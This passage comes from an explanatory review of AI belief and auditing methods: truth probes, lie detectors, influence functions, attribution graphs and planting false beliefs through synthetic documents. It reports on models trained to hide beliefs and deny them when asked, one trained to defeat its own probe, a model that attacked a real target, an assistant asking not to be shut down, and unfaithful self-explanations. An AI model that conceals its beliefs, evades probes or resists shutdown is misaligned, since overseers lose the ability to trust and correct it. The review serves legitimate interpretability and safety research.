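| 09:20 | 0.39 | Another person repeated the first one's story |
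| 09:30 | 0.70 | The user insisted that it works |

An auditor could see that the model handled the repeated story correctly and that no evidence supported the jump at 09:30. They could rerun the conversation without the user's remark to check whether it caused the jump. With hundreds of such histories, they could calculate a Martingale Score from the model's own numbers instead of GPT-4o's guesses. They could also compare the average change after evidence with the average change after insistence alone, which would expose the stubborn model that the Martingale Score fails to detect. They would need a separate check for whether the credences a model holds at one moment are consistent with each other.

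The history would be useful only if the model could not edit old entries, and even then errors could get in. In Bui's coding sessions, a user's mistaken complaint sometimes reappeared in a later record as though the model had verified it. On long tasks, models often skipped the record. A number in a log also may not determine what a model does. GPT-5, for example, changed its actions without changing its stated views. To check whether the model really held a credence of 0.39 at 09:10, an auditor needs evidence other than what the model wrote.

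## Does a model have beliefs, and can they be read from its internal activity?

Besides reading what a model writes, an auditor can examine its decisions and internal activity. Both could show what the model believes, if it has beliefs, which some researchers deny.

### Whether there is a belief to find

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models complete patterns in text and form no beliefs. They describe generation as a random walk on a graph whose points are words or pieces of words. On this account, a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, with no internal difference between them. Its answer is true only when the statistics of text happen to match the facts or when an outside tool supplies the facts. They argue that a larger model is more fluent because it estimates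 the probabilities better, but that it still has no beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) had already answered an earlier form of this argument in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They argue that it confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, and people came to track the truth about some things as a by-product. A model trained only to predict text may likewise learn to distinguish true claims from false ones, because this helps it predict. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as a hypothesis to test and accept that models may turn out to have no beliefs.

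Herrmann and Levinstein share the broader view that a belief is any state that plays the right role. Interpretationists, who also hold this view, look for beliefs in behaviour. They say a system has a belief if its actions are easy enough to predict by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. Herrmann and Levinstein instead look inside the model for a representation that marks a sentence as true or false and helps to determine the output. Their reasons are partly practical. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this may not work with a model, which can't receive a payout and may not want one. But researchers can record every number inside a model, change some of them and rerun it from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person.

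For some models the question may have no definite answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that the beliefs of current models may be underdetermined, meaning that the evidence fits several accounts of what a model believes and nothing settles which is right. They compare the problem to a dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Researchers can vary a model's situation in similar ways, but the prompt they use to do so can change what the model believes, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer may be sincere both times.

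### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation is usually right about things the model has had ample opportunity to learn. A representation that marked "Paris is in Japan" as true about as often as "Paris is in France" would fail this test, because it could not help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can apply the test only to settled facts, because a claim such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" has no agreed answer to compare with the reading.

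Coherence means that the readings are consistent with one another. If a model's activity represented "Seven is larger than two" as certainly true but "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as doubtful, the representation would be incoherent, since the second sentence follows from the first. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to one.

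Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects. A representation that marked truth in comparisons of numbers but not in statements about the locations of cities would not meet this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly for practical reasons. Without uniformity, researchers could not calibrate a probe on geography and then apply it to a subject where the model's beliefs are unknown.

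Use means that the model relies on the representation when it answers. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activity so that the representation marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model still recommends the umbrella, and its answers also stay the same after similar changes in many other cases, the representation does not meet the use requirement, even if it is accurate.

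### How to train and test a truth probe

A linear truth probe is the simplest tool for finding such a representation. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built their probes as follows:

1. They wrote simple statements whose truth nobody disputes, half of them false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Hanoi is in Poland".
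2. They ran each statement through the model and recorded the activations at one middle layer, above the final full stop. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the model has processed the whole statement by that point.
3. They subtracted the overall average from every list, then averaged the lists for the true statements (μ₊) and for the false ones (μ₋). The direction from one average to the other is the probe: θ = μ₊ − μ₋.
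4. They scored a new statement with activations x as p(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ is the same S-shaped function that turns reward scores into probabilities in preference training.

A real list has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 1). The overall average is then (2, 1.5), and θ is (2, 1). A new statement with activations (2.5, 2) differs from the overall average by (0.5, 0.5), so its score is σ(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the probe classes it as true. This score depends on the scale of the activations and would rise if they were all doubled, so it is not the model's credence.

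The weakest test of a probe is its accuracy on held-out statements of the same kind. A stronger test uses statements on other subjects and with other grammatical forms to see whether the probe generalizes. The strongest test adds θ to the model's activations while it processes a false statement and checks whether the model then labels the statement true. This last test concerns use, while the other two concern accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

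### What the early probes were reading

Marks and Tegmark's probes need statements that someone has already labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to manage without labels, in the hope of eliciting knowledge that people could not check. Their method answers each question both "Yes" and "No", and looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ with a low value of

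loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one. The second stops the method from giving 0.5 to everything. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while setting both to 0.5 gives 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

On ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested models with a series of wrongly answered questions placed before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA's activations stayed above 80%, which suggests that the model still represented the right answers internally when its output was wrong.

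Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* how easily a probe can mislead. They rebuilt a method that Azaria and Mitchell had published that year, which trains a small neural network on labelled statements. The probes classified about 82% of scientific facts correctly, but accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% when they inserted "not" into the statements. Chance accuracy would be about 50%, so the lower scores suggest that the probes were detecting something that "not" leaves unchanged, such as the close association between "Earth", "orbit" and "Sun". Adding negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

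More varied training data can remove a fault like this, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that other confounds are much harder to remove. Researchers have to train probes on settled facts, and nearly every settled fact is also believed by most Westerners and verifiable online. A probe that detects popular opinion will therefore pass the same tests as one that detects truth. Burns's unsupervised method faces the same objection. People who believe a claim mostly reject its negation, so popularity satisfies the formula about as well as truth does.

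Marks and Tegmark designed their study with these criticisms in mind. They trained probes on statements together with their opposites, such as "larger than" statements with "smaller than" ones, so that features other than truth would tend to cancel out. In the larger of Meta's LLaMA-2 models they tested, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They also tested whether probes detect likely text instead of truth. Most models would continue "The city of Paris is not in" with "France", so among negated statements the likelier ones tend to be false. On data like this, probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance, while truth probes did much better. These results are evidence against the claim that a model has no internal difference between true and false sentences.

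Marks and Tegmark also changed how LLaMA-2-13B judged statements about Spanish words by applying a direction learned from statements about cities. The shift from false to true scored 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts a false statement as confidently as a true one. The reverse shift scored 0.97. Directions from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well. So a probe can classify statements accurately without having found what the model uses to judge them. A direction learned from likely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54, which Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain.

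True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter version. A probe trained on one comparison in the smaller version would therefore have got the other backwards. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't tell truth apart from what people commonly believe, because all their statements are uncontroversial.

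### Do models believe what they say in character?

Role-play is a useful test because it separates what a model says from what it would normally treat as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had models speak as historical figures such as Darwin. For each of 15 characters, the study used false claims the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

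Sturgeon and colleagues produced the characters in several ways. They gave some models only instructions or biographical facts in the prompt, and trained others further on 300 answers written in character. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of the character's worldview, trains the model to prefer in-character answers to its own ordinary ones, and then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad material (here, harmful medical advice) makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects.

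A probe measured how far each method moved false claims towards the region of true ones, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true statement is 1. Two further tests examined behaviour. In one, the researchers attributed a false claim to the model, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it defended the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

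| Training | Probe shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The bottom row covers different falsehoods. Its probe shift is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, while its other figures are for a wider range of claims.

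Ordinary role-play seems to change what a model says much more than what it treats as true. After training on in-character answers, models defended Darwin's errors only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that both Darwin and modern science would accept. They often withdrew the error while still speaking as Darwin. Open Character Training went further, also making the model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original to deny modern truths.

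A statement's probe score is only loosely related to whether the model defends it. Models defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Training on in-character answers raised the score of the character's errors by only 0.05, to 0.43, which is nearly halfway to "true". An auditor who saw only the 0.43 might conclude that the model half-believed in the aether, when plausible falsehoods had scored almost as high before training. Deeper training can also move the truth direction, so an auditor who reused the original probe could misread an updated model. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on each altered model.

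*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt probes in this setting. It tested eight published probes on 8,916 human-reviewed responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given under the same character. A probe that follows the character's opinions may be measuring the wrong property, or the prompt may have changed the model's beliefs, as Smith and colleagues warn. We can't tell which from the probe score alone. The behavioural tests are therefore stronger evidence than the probes that ordinary role-play is shallow.

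### Inferring a belief from behaviour

A model with a stable belief about an event should act on that belief however the question is asked. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* without looking inside the models. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which condition in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they gave a model 16 separate prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test or take a bet.

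They then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability that the model says yes is

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit is the log-odds function from LawZero's guardrail, and α and β are fixed for each prompt. The probability rises with z, and β measures how sharply. As an invented example, suppose that a model should order a test when the chance of disease exceeds one third, and that β is 3. A model with a z of 0.2 would order the test about 11% of the time, and one with a z of 0.39 about 68% of the time. A model with no consistent view would behave in ways that no value of z could reproduce.

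For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could infer z from a model's probabilities and use that number alone to predict its decisions, or the reverse. Their predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of responses correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and remained accurate in fields and styles of question that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. Similarly, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), an earlier study, found that larger models passed checks on the consistency of their stated beliefs more often.

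For the best models, one plain request for a probability also gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. Weaker models were sensitive to wording. Three rules are equivalent for someone who maximizes the expected result: acting above a probability of one third, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and accepting a bet at two to one. But weaker models often needed a higher z before they would bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined for this effect, showed almost none.

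These results fit the interpretationist view well, but they come from single decisions about one uncertain event. Geng and colleagues found that in longer conversations, models' actions can change while their stated views stay the same. Actions also depend on goals, not just beliefs. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that a model that had attacked a real target often said attacking would be harmful when it was asked separately.

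"The model's belief" also does not always refer to one thing. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Much of what the model believed was therefore specific to a particular run. An auditor who questions a fresh copy of a model about an old decision may get an answer based on different reasoning from that behind the decision.

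### Do a model's credences obey the rules of probability?

A system that gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6 breaks the rules of probability, and someone could sell it bets that guarantee it a loss. At those probabilities, it should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if the claim is false. The two tickets cost $1.30 together and exactly one pays out, so the system loses 30 cents either way.

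Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, looked for such violations in TypeSafe's Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. Each of 160 test items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a sentence could follow from another sentence, contradict it or do neither. The researchers asked separately whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, whether one of the other two applied, and which of the three was right. The answers to these questions constrain each other, so the researchers could find violations without knowing the correct label.

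Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should have added up to one, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels should also have added up to one, but came to 1.14. For Qwen, the sum for a statement and its negation was off by 0.293 on average when Li and colleagues used the probability the model gave to "yes" as its next word, and by 0.122 when they asked it to write down a probability. With the next-word method, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

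A dated log of credences would have to record one of these numbers. The choice isn't obvious, but the written probability is better for now, because it is more coherent here and Smolin and Wilder found that written probabilities predict what capable models do. Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its extended reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons before answering might do better. An auditor could run the same checks on any system because they require no answer key, but a system could pass them and still have inaccurate credences.

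### Representations that steer an answer

Use is the hardest of the four standards to establish from behaviour alone, because it concerns what happens between the question and the answer. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) traced competing answers through that process to test one proposed indicator of consciousness, though it does not claim that models are conscious. For example, the researchers told a model that the capital of France is New York, asked it for the capital, and let it reason before it answered.

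To see which answer was active, they copied the activations from each layer and each step of the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, which they prompted to describe whatever it had received. They then counted how often the description mentioned "Paris" or "New York". If 12 sets of activations yielded "Paris" eight times and "New York" twice, the dominance of Paris over New York would be 8/12 − 2/12 = 0.5. Across many such questions, the median dominance of the true answer was:

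| What came before the question | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, credited to a Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an order to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A reliable source influenced the models more than an unreliable one, and a neutral mention of the wrong answer had little effect. When the researchers amplified the activity associated with one answer, the models gave that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, which is good evidence that they use this activity when answering.

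Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as whatever guides the model's response, and they say that this measure isn't evidence that the model takes something to be true. In the last row of the table, an instruction to obey the user made "New York" more dominant than an encyclopedia did, even though the instruction gives no information about France. A model could have "New York" ready because of the instruction while still representing the claim as false. An auditor checking whether a model was sincere would need a truth probe as well as this measure.

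### What a probe reading allows an auditor to say

Probes would be most valuable for catching a model that hides what it believes, but the best recent test of this use gave discouraging results. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models to conceal something. One of them acts on the assumption that its user is female. It uses feminine endings when translating her sentences into French, and its private reasoning mentions her sex, but when she asks, it denies having any information about it.

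On models that were only told to lie, two probes and a method based on word probabilities had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the 13 trained models, their accuracies fell to 0.50 to 0.65. A language model that read the models' private reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose hidden beliefs appear there. This choice was hard to avoid, because researchers can test a detector only on lies they have confirmed by some other means. They therefore learn least about beliefs that leave no readable trace. Models could also evade detection. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that its researchers trained to defeat their own probe.

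Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for such detectors. One is that they provide useful leads alongside other evidence, which remains plausible. The other is that they support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. They conclude that present methods fall far short of this second hope.

Suppose a probe gives a reading of 0.82 for the statement "The supplement prevents colds". This shows only that, when the model processed the sentence, its activity at one layer resembled its activity for statements labelled true more than for statements labelled false. If the probe has also passed tests with negations, new subjects and likely text, the resemblance is unlikely to be an accident of wording. If changing the activity changes the model's answers, the auditor can say that the model uses whatever the probe has found. Even then, the reading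 does not show that the model has a credence of 0.82 in the statement, and it gives no independent reason to think that the supplement works.

Comparing readings is safer than relying on a single one. In the imaginary log of the supplement conversation, the model's written credence jumped to 0.70 when the user insisted. The auditor could take readings with and without the user's remark. If the written credence rises but the reading doesn't change, the model may be deferring without being convinced. The auditor could look for confirmation by asking the model to make decisions that depend on whether the supplement works. A low reading for a sentence the model asserts would also be worth investigating. The absence of such readings would not rule out deception, because *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead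 people without saying anything false.

It is also harder to check a probe's reading about the supplement than about the capital of France. Herrmann and Levinstein say researchers can't test a probe on claims such as "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins", because there is no agreed answer to compare with the reading. Popular opinion and truth are most likely to differ on disputed questions like this, and an auditor has no direct way to check which of the two the probe is reading.

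## Can an answer be traced to the training data and internal steps that produced it?

A probe may suggest that a model treats a claim as true, but it can't show how the model came to do so. Training on billions of documents shaped the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any prompt, and the model then used those parameters to turn one particular prompt into an answer. An auditor may need to trace both stages, because a wrong answer can come from bad documents or from a misleading prompt that overrode what the model had learned correctly.

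### Searching the training data for the same words

The simplest way to connect an answer with training data is to search the data for the answer's wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes OLMo's training data, whereas many developers keep theirs private. The data for one OLMo model contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

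OLMoTrace uses an alphabetical index of the training data to look up any phrase quickly. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in that data and keeps about one for every 20 tokens, favouring long stretches with unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how much vocabulary they share with the conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

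When OLMo wrote a sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words, which a user could open and assess. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching page as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the date from other pages with different wording, and the matching page may be unreliable. Exact matching also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming the variables. Each new name interrupted a match, so in longer passages the true source no longer ranked first.

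### Influence functions

To find causes, researchers need to know what the model would have answered if a document had been missing from its training data. They could remove the document, retrain the model and compare, but nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence of a training document z on some quantity f, usually the log-probability of an answer, is

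I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The formula has three factors:

- **∇L(z, θ)** describes how the document pulls on the parameters. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document, and the gradient ∇L gives the change in loss for a small change in each parameter. Training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, hence the minus sign.
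- **H⁻¹** corrects for the rest of the training data. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the total loss curves around the current parameters. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the parameters in place and one more document hardly moves them. Where it is nearly flat, one document can move them a long way.
- **∇f(θ)** converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the answer's log-probability.

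Suppose a model had one parameter, with ∇f = 2, H = 4 and ∇L = −3. The influence would be −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. In a training set of 1,000 documents, adding a second copy of the document being measured would raise the answer's log-probability by about 1.5/1,000 = 0.0015. If H were 40, the effect would be a tenth as large.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues therefore approximated H with EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices. Calculating the gradients to score all the training data for a single question would also take about as much computation as training the model, so researchers score a sample.

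The formula also assumes that training ended at a unique point of lowest loss, which is generally untrue of language models. In earlier tests, influence functions had predicted the results of retraining poorly. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked their estimates against an easier target, the effect of giving a document slightly more weight while keeping the model close to its current state. A high score is evidence that the document pushes the finished model towards the answer, but it doesn't establish that a model trained without the document would have answered differently.

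### Documents that matter for facts and for reasoning

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare factual questions with simple mathematics. They asked two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, questions such as how tall the tallest mountain is and what (7 − 4) × 7 equals. Each model got 40 questions of each kind, and the researchers scored 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers.

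For the smaller model, the answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions, but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain the drop from 55% to 30%. Many of the mathematical answers missing from the top 500 documents appeared elsewhere in the sample, in documents that had little influence.

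The influential documents for mathematics tended to demonstrate a method. When the models calculated the slope of a line, for example, highly ranked documents included a JavaScript function and a textbook problem that gave the general formula. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to the others, whereas answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. An auditor can therefore hope to trace a fact to pages that state it, but may be able to trace a calculation only to pages that teach the procedure.

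These results come from a small sample of the training data and don't account for the later training that turned the models into assistants. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead rely on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant, and because questions that only looked mathematical did not produce the same pattern.

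The influence of training documents also becomes more abstract as models grow. Grosse and colleagues traced a response in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential documents shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the response but were about unrelated subjects, including politics. In a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential document was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Searching the training data for the response's wording would probably have missed this scene.

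### Where data attribution stands in 2026

Researchers can test a tracing method properly only if they already know which documents the model learned a fact from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ensured this by inventing facts, such as a function that always returns the same made-up value. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on documents about these facts, then used several tracing methods to find the documents behind each answer. If the model learned a fact from N documents, a method's score was the share of those documents that appeared in its top N results.

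With one document per fact, EK-FAC scored 0.70 and another method, TRAK, scored about 0.9. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, EK-FAC's score fell to 0.45 and TRAK's to below 0.1. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout, but the invented names made the search easy.

Yu and colleagues found two causes. The methods averaged their scores over every token in a document, although only a few tokens contained the fact. The usual loss also scales each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the tokens that state it count for only a hundredth of what they otherwise would. A loss based on log-odds removes this factor. Using that loss and averaging over only the highest-scoring tokens improved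 results by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Tracing is harder when the fact comes from pretraining, where the relevant text is scattered across a very large dataset. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the fact or pattern, they could attribute the learning to those sentences. They checked whether influence functions picked out the same sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern itself. How often they did varied with the method, model size and subject.

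Influence scores also may not reliably predict what happens when developers change the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing documents or changing their weight. For now, data attribution can suggest where a belief came from, but an auditor needs a retraining experiment to confirm the source.

### Attribution graphs

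Even a complete list of influential documents would not show what the model did with a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, present a method developed at Anthropic for following those steps. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that lead from the words of a prompt to the next word of the answer. The researchers build one as follows:

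1. They train a replacement for the parts of the model that process information at each word. The original neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The replacement consists of features, only a small number of which are active at a time, and many of which stand for a recognizable concept. The largest version for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.
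2. For the prompt under study, they add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it draws information from. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
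3. They calculate how strongly each feature contributes to later ones. The contribution is the feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the link, and a feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives.
4. They remove the least important parts of the graph and group features with similar meanings by hand.
5. They suppress or activate features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

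The last step matters because the graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same output by a different route from the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the check with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". So the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, although the graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

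### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Researchers can also use attribution graphs to test a model's statements about itself. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95. The graph for this answer had two main pathways. One estimated the size of the result, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get a sum of about 92. The other found the last digit using a memorized rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The two pathways together produced 95.

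When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of the procedure the model described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method.

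The claim was true and the stated reasons were sound arithmetic, so an auditor who checked only those would have found no fault. The explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce it. This makes the example a weaker test of reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

### What the graphs leave unexplained

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are from these successful cases, and even here they say their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

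Ameisen and colleagues measured the gaps on a smaller, 18-layer model. Without corrections, the replacement predicted the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Two further scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. If a "say Austin" feature receives 4 units of input from Texas features, 3 from "say a capital" features and 1 from an error node, readable parts of the graph supply seven eighths of its input. The completeness score, which averages this share over the whole graph and gives more weight to important nodes, was 0.80. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. It was 0.61, so by that measure about two fifths of the influence on the output began in error nodes.

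The method fails altogether on some prompts. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Graphs also normally omit inactive features, although their inactivity may explain the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and recognizing a famous name suppresses them.

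The largest gap is attention, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph connected the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. An auditor could meet the same problem with the drug question whose user suggested option B, because the graph might show that the answer drew on a "B" in the prompt but not why the model chose it. Rerunning the question without the suggestion, as Yao and colleagues did, would be a simpler way to find out whether the suggestion affected the answer.

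Later work has made the graphs easier to produce and somewhat more complete. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for making them from models whose parameters are public. *ADAG* (2026) groups the features and describes the groups automatically, and it can work with a model's own neurons, so nobody has to train a replacement first. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features differ from layer to layer. Over 100 prompts, it scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, which is 0.04 and 0.008 higher than a version with a fixed number in each layer. These gains are modest, and the scores aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the models and prompts differ. The new design replaces the same parts of the model as earlier ones, so attention remains unexplained.

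### Planting a belief whose origin is known

Both kinds of tracing are hard to check on a model's ordinary beliefs, because nobody knows how the model actually acquired them. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a false belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this with synthetic document finetuning in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They described a world in which a false claim was true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then wrote 40,000 varied documents set in that world, including news articles and textbook chapters. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result.

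They compared this method with two others, stating the falsehood persuasively in the prompt and editing the model's parameters directly. To find out how deeply the model held each of 24 false beliefs, they tested three things:

- **Generality.** Does the belief affect related tasks? They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the belief survive a challenge? They told the model that it had been trained on something false, or had another model argue against the belief over four turns.
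- **Internal representation.** Does the model's activity for the planted claim resemble its activity for true statements?

Direct editing seldom produced a coherent belief. Beliefs from the prompt and from the synthetic documents both influenced related tasks, but those from the prompt often did not survive being challenged, while those from the documents mostly did. Giving a reasoning model more time to think did not reliably weaken the beliefs from the documents. One reasoning trace included a statement that 350°F was the common advice but still ended with 450°F.

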